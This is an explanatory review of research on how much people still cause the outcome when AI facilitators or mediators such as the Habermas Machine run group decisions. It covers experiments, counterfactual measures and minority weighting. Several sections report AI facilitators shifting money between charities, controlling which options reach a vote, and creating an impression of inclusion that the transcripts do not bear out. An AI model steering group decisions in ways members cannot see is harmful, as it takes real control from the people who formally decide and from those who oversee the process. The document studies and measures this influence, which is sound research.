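# Measuring how much humans still cause the outcome in AI-assisted group decisions

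## What would it mean for the people in a group to have caused its decision?

Groups that make decisions together, such as hiring panels, boards and citizens' assemblies, usually have someone to run the discussion. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, now do part of that job. An AI facilitator summarises what members have said, prompts the quiet ones, asks questions or drafts a joint text, but it has no vote. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, note that people increasingly bring AI assistants into meetings and that organisations have begun to add shared assistants to their group workspaces. The people still have the final say, but counting their votes does not show how much the result still depends on them.

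For example, suppose a committee of five must choose between plan A and plan B. Privately, three members favour B and two favour A. They discuss the plans, an AI facilitator summarises the discussion, and they vote 4 to 1 for plan A, because two of the three who favoured B have switched. Suppose also that without the AI, all five would have kept to their first views and plan B would have won by 3 to 2, although nobody could observe this in real life.

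Four people voted for plan A and nobody forced them, but plan B would have won without the AI. Everyday judgement is a poor guide to who caused plan A, because people mean more by "cause" than making a difference. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person who raises money by hacking bank accounts on an AI's instructions. They rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, by 83 points to 57 on average, and as more blameworthy. But their judgements of what would have happened otherwise did not differ between the human and the AI.

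### The right to decide and the power to change the result

Economists have a version of this problem that predates AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model, a boss and a subordinate investigate a set of possible projects, and each has some probability of learning what the projects are worth. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests overlap enough, because a blind pick could turn out worse.

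The two kinds of authority can differ widely. For example, if the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the boss chooses for herself in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), she approves the subordinate's proposal, although she could have overruled it every time. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead. Overload and urgency further reduce the share of decisions she makes herself because they leave her less time to find things out.

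Committee members who skim a long discussion and rely on the summary are in a similar position to the uninformed boss. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the argument to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about research teams, where controlling which hypotheses and evidence people see can shape a decision without the right to approve it.

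Conversely, a group member can have a vote but little influence. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, put an AI on ten small committees, each with two English teachers, to rank three student essays. The AI had an equal vote but played a secondary role, because it could not take up the teachers' arguments or follow the discussion as it developed. The study is out of date as a report on AI's abilities, but it remains a clear example of a vote with little influence.

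Causal influence is broader than either kind of authority. A person has causal influence on a decision if it would have been different had they behaved differently, whether they vote, chair the meeting or only make a persuasive argument. For the participants as a group, human influence is how much the outcome would change if their views, information or votes were different.

### Gates and switches

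Engineers and lawyers often use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to distinguish them by causal structure. A person in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces decisions by default and the person stands outside it, able to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the constitutive role a gate and the corrective role a switch. For example, a computer that acts only once a human approves has a gate, while one that acts unless a human vetoes within a time limit has a switch, although a well-known scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become, and one person can hold both roles.

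The five committee members are together a gate, because there is no decision without their votes. Each member is also a gate if the rules require all five ballots, but not if three votes are enough. A chair who may throw out the AI's summary and order a new one is a switch.

When people act as a gate, no decision would exist without them, but different opinions might not have led to a different decision. A member who approves everything is as necessary to each approval as one who reads every page. Baum and Laux therefore add a second test, which is whether the human could have formed the same judgement by independent means. A committee member who arrived late and read only the summary casts the same kind of ballot as one who followed the whole discussion, but can't check the summary against that discussion.

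### What would have happened otherwise

All of these definitions rest on counterfactuals, or what would have happened if one thing had been different. A group decides only once, with or without the facilitator, so researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same group. Instead, they study many groups and randomly choose which ones get a facilitator. The two sets of groups will then be alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their decisions too large to be luck is the facilitator's effect.

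Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, did this with human moderators. They divided 107 Yale students, who did not know they were in an experiment, into 24 small groups to discuss their course's writing requirement before a binding vote. Some moderators stayed neutral. Others, chosen at random, read out three short scripted statements for one option and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads. Under neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the less popular option. Statements in its favour raised that share by about 20 percentage points, although the moderators had complained that the script left them paralysed and without influence.

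Any figure of this kind depends on the starting point. Under neutral moderators, 83% of students already backed the popular option, so no moderator could have added more than 17 points to its support. The figure is also a net average. A rise of 20 points could mean that the statements won over 20 students in a hundred and put off none, or that they won over 30 and put off 10. We cannot tell from the average which students, or which groups, would have decided otherwise.

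Facilitators do not always matter either. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. By Spada and Vreeland's account, differences between discussion leaders explained over a third of the variation in what groups concluded. In Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues brought together a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss the country's gas revenues and found no evidence that facilitators had swayed the results.

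### Where a facilitator can act

A facilitator without a vote, and without any stated opinion, still has at least five places at which to affect the result.

One is the list of options and the order in which the group takes them. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of a flying club's vote on its fleet of aircraft, reports that control of the agenda alone can sometimes be enough to control the decision. Suppose the committee has a third plan, C, and two members rank the plans B, A, C, two rank them A, C, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. Between A and B, the committee still prefers B by 3 to 2. But if the facilitator puts B against C first, C wins by 3 to 2, and A then beats C by 4 to 1, so plan A wins without anyone changing their mind. If the first vote were between A and C instead, A would win it and then lose to B.

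Options can also drop out before any vote. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems help settle which possibilities look realistic or responsible, so the choice appears intact from outside. The argument is philosophical rather than empirical, but a record of the final vote would miss the kind of influence it describes.

A summary can also influence the decision even if every sentence in it is true, for example by including the savings that plan A promises but omitting one member's worry about maintenance. The choice of whom to prompt can change the result too, because quiet members may hold different views from talkative ones. In Spada and Vreeland's experiment, a rule that everyone must speak before anyone spoke twice raised the vote for the less popular option by 17 points in the first discussion, regardless of what the moderator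 said. The rule had no detectable effect in the second discussion, which was about exams.

An AI can also choose the wording of a compromise. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that takes in each member's written opinion and drafts a set of candidate group statements, 32 for example. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner from those predicted rankings. Members then rank the statements they receive and write criticisms, which are used to revise the draft. The members have real chances to object, but the process eliminates most of the candidate wordings before anyone has read them.

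Finally, the decision can depend on when discussion stops. A facilitator that calls the vote as soon as A pulls ahead favours A. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built instead countered early agreement by sending a message that argued for an alternative when members agreed too fast. A model scored each possible intervention from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, and the system sent only those that scored above 70. The designers set that threshold, and it helps determine how long an early agreement goes unchallenged. Interventions in the process can change outcomes with real stakes. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports a charity-allocation experiment in which one facilitator changed how the money was allocated without improving consensus.

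### Compared with what?

"The AI changed the decision" is incomplete until we specify what we are comparing the decision with. Three comparisons are common, and they can give different answers about the same committee.

Removing the AI and leaving the group to itself measures what the AI adds to ordinary practice. Córdova and colleagues chose this baseline because most groups have no facilitator. This baseline cannot separate the effect of this particular AI from the effect of having any facilitator. If a competent human chair would also have led the committee to plan A, the AI's own leanings explain little of the committee's choice.

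Replacing the AI with a human or with another AI addresses that problem. Tessler and colleagues report that participants endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements more than those of human mediators, though this doesn't show how groups would do with neither. Park compared versions of the same model before and after alignment, the training a vendor uses to fit a model to its chosen values, and found that this training changed which stakeholders the model prioritized. A committee's choice of vendor could therefore bias the advice it receives.

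The remaining comparison keeps the AI and changes the people's opinions, facts or votes. Only this comparison measures human influence. Park ran a similar test on models alone, changing the circumstances described to a model and checking whether its recommendation reversed. After alignment, the model was much less able to reverse its recommendation. An AI facilitator that rigid could push a group in the same direction whatever its members said.

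The AI's effect and the people's influence are thus separate quantities, and both can be large at once. Suppose the facts that all five committee members share point to plan B, but some members know other facts that never come up when the group talks unaided. The table shows the decision under two imaginary facilitators. Facilitator X draws out the unshared facts, while facilitator Y favours plan A regardless of the facts.

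| | Unshared facts favour A | Unshared facts favour B |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Plan B | Plan B |
| Facilitator X | Plan A | Plan B |
| Facilitator Y | Plan A | Plan A |

When the unshared facts favour A, both facilitators change the decision from B to A, which is the largest effect the AI can have. Comparing the decisions along a row shows human influence. With X, the decision changes when the members know different facts. With Y it stays the same, so Y is steering the group, because the shift comes from the AI's own tendencies. The members' facts also make no difference without an AI, so X gives their knowledge an influence it otherwise lacks. The committee's story, in which it chooses plan A with the AI and plan B without it, is consistent with both X and Y.

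Córdova and colleagues' own experiment looks more like X. They asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates in a hidden profile task, where a group can find the best option only if members share facts that each holds alone. The AI did not know the candidates' attributes. Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly (32.6%). Some groups had an AI that addressed everyone, and others had one that messaged members privately; in each case, 26 of 46 chose correctly (56.5%). If the AI had only moved groups off their first favourite at random, about a third would have ended up with the right candidate, so the information behind the further improvement must have come from the members. When the AI addressed the whole group, members disclosed on average 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the AI.

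The result does not fit X perfectly. Private messages raised accuracy just as much without significantly increasing disclosure, and a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so some of the gain may have come from members agreeing more readily. Córdova and colleagues also did not vary the members' facts while holding the facilitator fixed. Their result supports a large human influence, but that influence is inferred from what the AI did not know and was not measured.

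## Does adding an AI facilitator change what a group decides?

Córdova and colleagues found that groups with an AI facilitator were much more likely to agree on the best candidate in a hiring task. Two larger randomised experiments had more mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, AI facilitators shifted money away from one charity but didn't bring people closer to agreement. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) found that an AI got groups to share more information, but those groups made no better decisions than groups without it.

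### Dividing money among charities

The charity task has no right answer, so a different outcome reflects different choices, not better or worse ones. A Google DeepMind team had 879 online participants, in groups of three, help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately split an imaginary budget among three of the charities, discussed them by text for five minutes, and privately split the budget again. Groups whose members agreed more had more weight in the final payout, which gave people a reason to converge.

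The main experiment involved 675 people in 225 groups. Each group completed three rounds in random order, one without AI and one with each of two facilitators that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summarising facilitator recapped proposals and points of agreement, and was instructed not to suggest figures or ideas of its own. The troubleshooting facilitator was instructed to post only when it detected one of six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons.

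The researchers mainly wanted to know whether facilitation increased consensus, which they scored from 0 to 100, where 100 means all three members split the money identically. Discussion raised the average score from 88.7 to 95.9 without AI, from 87.6 to 96.1 with the summarising facilitator, and from 87.9 to 95.0 with the troubleshooting one. The differences between these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Consensus also had little room to rise, since groups without AI started about 11 points below the maximum and at least half of their discussions ended in full agreement. The result is therefore weak evidence about groups whose members disagree widely at the start.

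The groups' final allocations did change. The average final share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the troubleshooting facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The larger drop is about a sixth of the 33% that each charity would get in an equal three-way split. A consensus score does not capture this shift, because three people who all give a charity 30% agree as fully as three who all give it 40%. Nobody would have noticed the shift from the payout either, because the charity received $838, slightly more than an equal ninth of the money.

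The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and the researchers did not choose the number of groups for it. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance. The reported probability for these shifts is below 1 in 1,000, so chance is unlikely to explain them even across 18 comparisons. However, each group met each charity only once, so the comparison is between different sets of groups, roughly 75 per condition. It also uses people's final allocations rather than the change from their first ones, so part of the gap could come from people who already liked the charity less. Repeating the experiment with this charity named in advance would be a much stronger test.

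After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest that facilitators shift allocations by restating the figures members propose, so that an unusual proposal becomes a reference point for everyone or gains legitimacy from the repetition. One example comes from a smaller experiment with 204 people, which compared three AI models under a one-sentence prompt. A group had to divide money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had chosen 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Another had given half to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but was willing to change. The AI repeated both splits, and nine seconds later the first member offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity. The AI then put that split to the group, asked each member in turn whether they were comfortable with it, and announced it as the final decision with two minutes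 of discussion left. However, all three members preferred the animal charities from the start, and might have reached the same split without the AI.

In another group, the AI, GPT-5 mini, supplied the reference points itself by posting three possible splits before anyone had mentioned a figure. The first member to respond picked one of them.

Restating proposals can explain only part of the shift, because it was mainly the summarising facilitator's job and the shift was larger with the troubleshooting facilitator. Restating also does not explain why this charity's share fell, since repeating an unusually generous proposal should raise it. The researchers call the shift "algorithmic steering", but that name assumes that the AI's tendencies caused it, rather than what members had said.

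### Feeling included and taking part

Participants clearly preferred the rounds with an AI. In explaining why, they mentioned inclusion in 90 comments about the summarising facilitator and 106 about the troubleshooting one. One person wrote that the AI "made sure everyone was heard".

The transcripts show no such improvement. Members sent an average of 14.0 messages per discussion with either facilitator and 15.0 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Inequality, measured as the variance in how many messages each member of a group sent, was 2.22 without AI, 2.39 with the summarising facilitator and 2.14 with the troubleshooting one. These values are not clearly different. The troubleshooting facilitator selected "invite quiet voices" as its strategy 251 times, although not every choice led to a message. The summarising facilitator wrote 59% of all the words in its discussions.

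The researchers call this gap an "illusion of inclusion", which slightly overstates their evidence. A quiet member may reasonably feel included because someone responds to her one message, and a count of messages would miss that. The surveys that people filled in after each round also don't show that they felt more included with an AI facilitator. Average agreement with "I felt heard and understood during the discussion" was 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with each facilitator. The impression of inclusion appears only in people's explanations of which round they liked best.

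*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* also states in its abstract that participants reported "greater trust in the process" under the conditions where the AI shifted allocations, but the surveys in its appendix contain no question about trust. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions, and participants rated how well the group worked together at 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with each facilitator. Participants preferred the facilitated rounds, and the claim of greater trust is an interpretation of that preference.

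Alsobay and colleagues found almost the reverse. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with their AI facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. Yet members with the facilitator did not feel more able to contribute or to influence the decision. In the hiring experiment, people gave higher ratings on seven of eight questions to an AI that addressed the whole group than to one that messaged them privately, although groups made the same number of correct decisions with each. Participants' ratings are therefore a poor guide to who took part and to how the AI affected the outcome.

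### How a hidden profile task works

When a group divides money among charities, nobody can tell whether a shift in allocations made the decision better or worse. Hidden profile tasks, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus pioneered in the 1980s, have a correct answer that no member can work out alone. Researchers give some facts to everyone and others to only one or a few members, so that most or all members start out favouring the wrong option.

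In the hiring task, three candidates were each rated "average", "good" or "exceptional" on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Every member could see the ratings for four attributes, plus two that nobody else could see. The table shows how many "exceptional" ratings each member could see before the discussion.

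| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All facts combined | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, so a vote before the discussion would be a three-way tie. If members 1 and 2 share everything they know, A and B tie at three, and only member 3's knowledge of A's collaborations can break the tie, so the group needs information from all three members.

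Alsobay and colleagues built a harder version. Five members had to choose one of three imaginary cities to host a sporting event, and each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30 facts about the cities. If each advantage counts as +1 and each drawback as −1, Eldoron scores 6 on all 30 facts, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on each member's own facts, Myloria scores 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. All five therefore start out favouring Myloria, the wrong city, and would choose it unanimously if they voted immediately.

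Groups tend to do badly at these tasks because members talk mostly about what everyone already knows and more readily mention facts that support their own favourite option. Some members also say little, so whatever only they know never comes up.

### More facts, but no better decisions

The city experiment is the only one of the three with human facilitators. Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned 281 groups to four conditions. Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, which was either a human who joined as a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Neither had any information about the cities, and both had the same core instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

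Groups with the AI mentioned on average 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The human facilitators made no detectable difference. The gain therefore came from something this AI did, not just from having a facilitator. One likely reason is that the AI addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never did so. But they were untrained people recruited for a short online study, so the comparison is not evidence about professionals.

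The additional facts did not lead to better decisions. Eldoron won in 31% of groups with no help, 21% of those that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with the AI. Differences of this size could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from a fall of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The researchers chose the number of groups to detect a change in the facts shared, so they could have missed a moderate effect on decisions. But a rise of 24 points, like the one in the hiring task, is hard to reconcile with these results.

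The researchers worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had simply added up the facts its members mentioned. Eldoron would have won in 63% of groups with the AI and 60% of groups with no help, so the extra facts that the AI helped members share hardly changed which city the evidence favoured. Groups also needed help using the facts, since at least 40% of those with the AI mentioned enough to favour Eldoron and still chose another city. In a statistical model of the choices between Eldoron and Myloria, Myloria's score had nearly twice as much weight as Eldoron's, which fits with people sticking to their first favourite.

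### From facts to a unanimous vote

The AI in the hiring task raised correct decisions by 24 points without knowing the candidates' ratings. However, the prompt for the shared facilitator listed which attributes each member had information about, such as mentorship and teaching for member 1, so the AI could ask the right member about each attribute.

In the candidate task, the AI also did part of the group's reasoning in its summaries. It was instructed to list and count the exceptional ratings mentioned so far for each candidate, and the candidate with the most was by definition the best. Once members had named the relevant facts, the summary came close to stating the answer. The city AI also kept a tally, but nobody had told participants how to weigh factors such as humidity and nightlife against each other.

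A supplementary table in Córdova and colleagues' paper helps show how much of the improvement came from better information. It sorts the groups by how many members could tell from their own notes and the chat that A was ahead. All three members could tell in 19 of 46 groups with the shared AI, compared with 15 of 46 without AI.

| Members who could see that A was ahead | Correct without AI | Correct with shared AI |
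|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 5 of 20 | 7 of 18 |
| Two | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 9 of 15 | 13 of 19 |

Suppose the groups with the shared AI had voted correctly only as often as equally informed groups without AI. We would then expect 5 × 1/8 + 18 × 5/20 + 4 × 0/3 + 19 × 9/15, or about 16.5, of them to be correct. In fact, 26 were correct, compared with 15 of the groups without AI. By this rough calculation, better information accounts for only one or two of the 11 additional correct groups. The rest came from groups that made better use of similar information or agreed more readily. The calculation is only suggestive and can't show how much each cause contributed, because some rows contain very few groups and well-informed groups may differ from others in ways the table does not capture.

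Groups agreed more readily when they had an AI. Both the shared and the private AI raised the number of messages expressing agreement by nearly 60%, after adjusting for how much each group talked, and at least quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. Only unanimous votes could count as correct, so an AI that persuaded a hesitant third member to agree would have raised the score even if the other two had already found the right answer without it. The improvement might have been smaller under the majority rule that Alsobay and colleagues used.

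Córdova and colleagues excluded 42 groups in which someone never cast a final vote, a rule they had set in advance. If the AI affected who dropped out, the remaining groups would no longer be strictly comparable.

### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the results of the two hidden profile experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in the hiring task runs from about 4 to 44 points and barely overlaps with the interval for the city task. The true effects could still be much closer together than the estimates are. The experiments also differ in many ways, as the table shows.

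| | Charity task | City task | Hiring task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| People deciding | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Discussion time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | At least 5 minutes |
| Starting point | Same facts, close to agreement | All favour the same wrong city | Each favours a different candidate |
| How to choose | Personal values | Weigh pros and cons | Count exceptional ratings |
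| When the AI posts | When it judges that its instructions call for it | Every 90 seconds and when addressed | When a helpfulness score passes a threshold |
| Incentive | Agreement gives more weight in the payout | Flat payment | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote |
| Main result | No clear change in consensus, but less money for one charity | More facts, no clear change in decisions | More correct decisions |

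Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator did better because of its design. It addressed three known problems by summarising when there was too much information, prompting quiet members, and arguing for an alternative when the group agreed too early. It also intervened when the conversation seemed to need it rather than on a fixed schedule. This explanation is plausible, particularly because some participants in the city task complained of repetitive messages and feeling rushed. But nobody ran the hiring task with the same AI posting every 90 seconds, so the benefit of better timing is a guess.

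Another possible explanation is that GPT-5, the newer model, is better than GPT-4o at deciding what a group needs to hear. However, GPT-4o was already good at getting people to share facts, so GPT-5 would have had to help mainly with using those facts.

The tasks might matter more than either. One of the three people in a hiring group begins with the right candidate and can argue for her, while nobody in a city group begins with Eldoron. Counting exceptional ratings is also easier than weighing a city's strengths and weaknesses, and the hiring groups had a financial incentive to answer correctly. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could have produced the contrast. Random assignment within each experiment doesn't make its groups comparable with those in the other. Showing that one feature was responsible would require an experiment that changes only that feature.

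The smaller charity experiment made one such comparison by varying only the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per discussion and Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote 226, while the humans sent 10.3 messages with Gemini and 12.4 with Haiku. The choice of model thus changed how much opportunity people had to talk, but consensus did not clearly differ.

The shared and private facilitators in the hiring task are harder to compare because their prompts also contained different information. The shared facilitator's prompt listed which attributes each of the three members held, while a private facilitator's prompt listed only its own member's. Groups did equally well with either, but groups can reach the same score in different ways. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs hold video discussions with a voice AI. The AI also offered opinions,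 so it was more of a participant than a facilitator. When it was present in the shared call, the pairs assessed what it said more critically but felt socially obliged to engage with it. When people consulted it in private, they used it to back up their own positions and didn't notice it persuading them, because it seemed to be validating their views.

The Habermas Machine writes a text for the group to endorse. None of the facilitators in the three larger experiments did this, so the results do not apply to that use of AI.

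### What random assignment leaves unmeasured

Each of the three experiments can measure the effect of the AI through random assignment, but not human influence, because none of them changed what the participants knew or thought while keeping the AI the same.

The charity experiment comes closest, because it recorded everyone's allocation before the discussion. On one measure of how far individuals moved from their first allocations, the average was 14.7 without AI, 15.4 with the troubleshooting facilitator and 15.7 with the summarising one. People changed their minds about as much with the AI as without it, even though one charity ended up with less. But the experiment didn't randomise people's first opinions. People who start with an extreme allocation may also be more stubborn or more talkative, so a link between first opinions and final results would not show how much the opinions themselves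 mattered.

In the hiring task, all 138 groups had the same facts, and the right answer was always candidate A. Suppose the researchers added a second version in which A and B swap all their ratings, making B the best candidate. In the original version, 57% of groups with the AI voted unanimously for A. If only 10% did so in the swapped version, changing the members' facts would have lowered the rate by 47 points, and human influence would be large. If 50% did, the drop would be only 7 points. The AI would then be leading groups to choose A almost regardless of the evidence, perhaps because A comes first in the list.

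The original experiment would show the same 24-point improvement in both cases. The first case is more plausible, because an AI without access to the ratings has no obvious reason to favour A. Still, when no member could see that A was ahead, 6 of the 11 groups with either kind of AI chose A unanimously, compared with 1 of the 8 groups without AI. There are too few groups to settle the question, but the swapped version would test it directly.

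## How much of an AI-written group statement comes from the participants?

It is hard to trace what each member contributed to the result when an AI only manages a discussion. It is easier when the AI writes the group's statement, because researchers can compare the text with what members wrote beforehand or run the AI again with different opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested one such system, the Habermas Machine, on more than 5,000 people in the UK. They found that participants' criticisms improved the statements and that minority opinions had at least proportional weight on average. They did not measure how much the statements would change with a different AI, so the participants' share of the influence is still unknown. The system was built on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so its results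 are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Which steps people control

In the main experiments, groups of about five people discussed three questions in an hour. Members had five minutes to write a private opinion on each question, and wrote 65 words on average. The Habermas Machine then drafted 16 candidate statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked a winner from those rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method.

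The system repeated this process to produce several winning drafts, which the members ranked themselves. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports four winning drafts, so the AI wrote 64 drafts and the members read four of them. The table shows who controls each step, including the later round of critiques and revision.

| Step | Who controls it |
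|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researchers, from a list drafted by an AI |
| Writing opinions | Members |
| Drafting candidate statements | AI |
| Predicting each member's ranking | AI, using the member's opinion |
| Simulated election | Fixed voting rule, using the AI's predictions |
| Ranking the winning drafts | Members |
| Writing critiques | Members |
| Revising, with another simulated election | AI, using opinions and critiques |
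| Ranking the revisions and choosing between old and new | Members |

Members can ask for a particular statement in their critiques, but they can vote only for statements the AI has drafted. Blair and Larson (2025) call this a new form of agenda control in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, because the model determines which compromises reach the vote.

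Human and AI influence are hardest to separate in the simulated election, which counts the AI's guesses about how members would vote, based on what they wrote. If a member leaves an important condition out of her paragraph, the AI votes for her without that information. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did more than any other step to produce statements that groups endorsed. Blair and Larson tested a simpler kind of prediction on 42 people's opinions about abortion, using a model with no special training for the task. Its predictions improved when it was given more of each person's opinion, but even with the full text, they matched people's actual ratings only weakly.

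### Withholding the critiques

Members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time, perhaps only because they had put more work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the AI wrote some of the new statements without seeing them. Members ranked the statements higher when the AI had read their critiques, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

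This is direct evidence of human influence, because the researchers changed the human input and kept the AI the same. However, they measured how much people liked the statements, not how far the critiques changed the content. They also withheld all of a group's critiques at once, so the result does not show whether any one member made a difference.

A statement can be popular without being representative. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%, but outside readers found no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

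### Where the minority weights come from

The researchers used text embeddings to estimate how much each side contributed to a statement. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, here 768, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, the researchers embedded one sentence that agreed with a proposal, such as raising taxes, and one that disagreed. The line between those two points forms a scale from disagreement to agreement, and every opinion and group statement has a score on it.

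Suppose that 0 means full disagreement and 1 means full agreement. In a group of five, the three members who agree have an average score of 0.8, the two who disagree have an average of 0.2, and the group statement scores 0.56. If *w* is the minority's weight, then

0.2*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.56

and *w* is 0.4, which matches the minority's 40% share of the group. The researchers used regression to estimate these weights across many groups. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. In the revised statements, it rose to 0.36.

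The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it and win concessions. That is plausible, but vaguer wording could also raise the weight. In the example, a rise from 0.29 to 0.36 would move the statement's score from about 0.63 to 0.58, and a vague statement would also score closer to the middle.

The researchers also found that 96% of group statements scored within the range of their members' opinions, so the AI rarely took a more extreme position than anyone in the group. This is only weak evidence that the members shaped the text, because a bland statement written without reading their opinions would also tend to fall between the two sides of a divided group.

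A single agree–disagree scale doesn't capture people's reasons or conditions. For example, one opponent of lowering the voting age to 16 might think teenagers know too little about politics, while another worries about pressure from parents. A statement that addresses only the first concern could get the same score as one that addresses only the second. The scale is also a rough measure of which side people are on. Opinion scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions people reported, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation in them.

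### Looking for bias in the AI

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of the questions there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Separate groups might move in the same direction because one side has better arguments, or because the same AI is steering them all.

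To test for steering, the researchers checked whether people were more likely to move towards agreement when more of their group's statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They found no clear link, but the estimate (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07) was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. In a similar test in the main experiments, they found no clear link between seeing more majority-leaning statements and moving towards the majority.

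Other results suggest that the procedure matters more than this particular AI. When 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, their groups became no more united. With the Habermas Machine, the gap between the percentage of members who agreed and the percentage who disagreed grew by about eight points. An exploratory analysis found a similar change with human mediators in rounds where members preferred the human's statement to the AI's.

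But both bias tests used the agree–disagree scale, so they could have missed an AI that consistently favoured one kind of argument. Both tests also examined statements from only one system. Giving the same opinions to a different AI and comparing the statements would show more directly what the first one added.

### Minority opinions in newer summaries

General-purpose models don't necessarily give minority opinions as much weight as the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, as summarisers. For two questions, each model summarised 1,000 people's opinions. Another model, trained on human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion.

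Summaries were less representative of people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them. The gap was up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about how AI changes people's lives. Opinions that an algorithm identified as unusual scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than others on average. When the researchers divided people at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002.

The two ways of identifying a minority picked out largely different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many people who felt they were in a minority held fairly common views, and many with unusual reasons didn't realise their reasons were unusual. A mediator that protects one of these minorities could therefore neglect the other.

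These gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48). The summarisers also lacked the simulated election and critiques that the Habermas Machine uses to correct its statements, so these results do not contradict the Habermas Machine results.

### Guaranteeing the minority some influence

A fair average can hide unfair treatment in individual groups. Suppose a 40% minority gets everything it wants in two groups out of five and nothing in the other three. Its average weight is 0.4, equal to its share of the members, but it has no influence in most groups.

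Chooi and colleagues raise this objection to the Habermas Machine and partly blame its voting rule. Under the Schulze method, a statement that beats every other statement in head-to-head votes always wins. So if three of five members share a favourite, it wins however much the other two dislike it.

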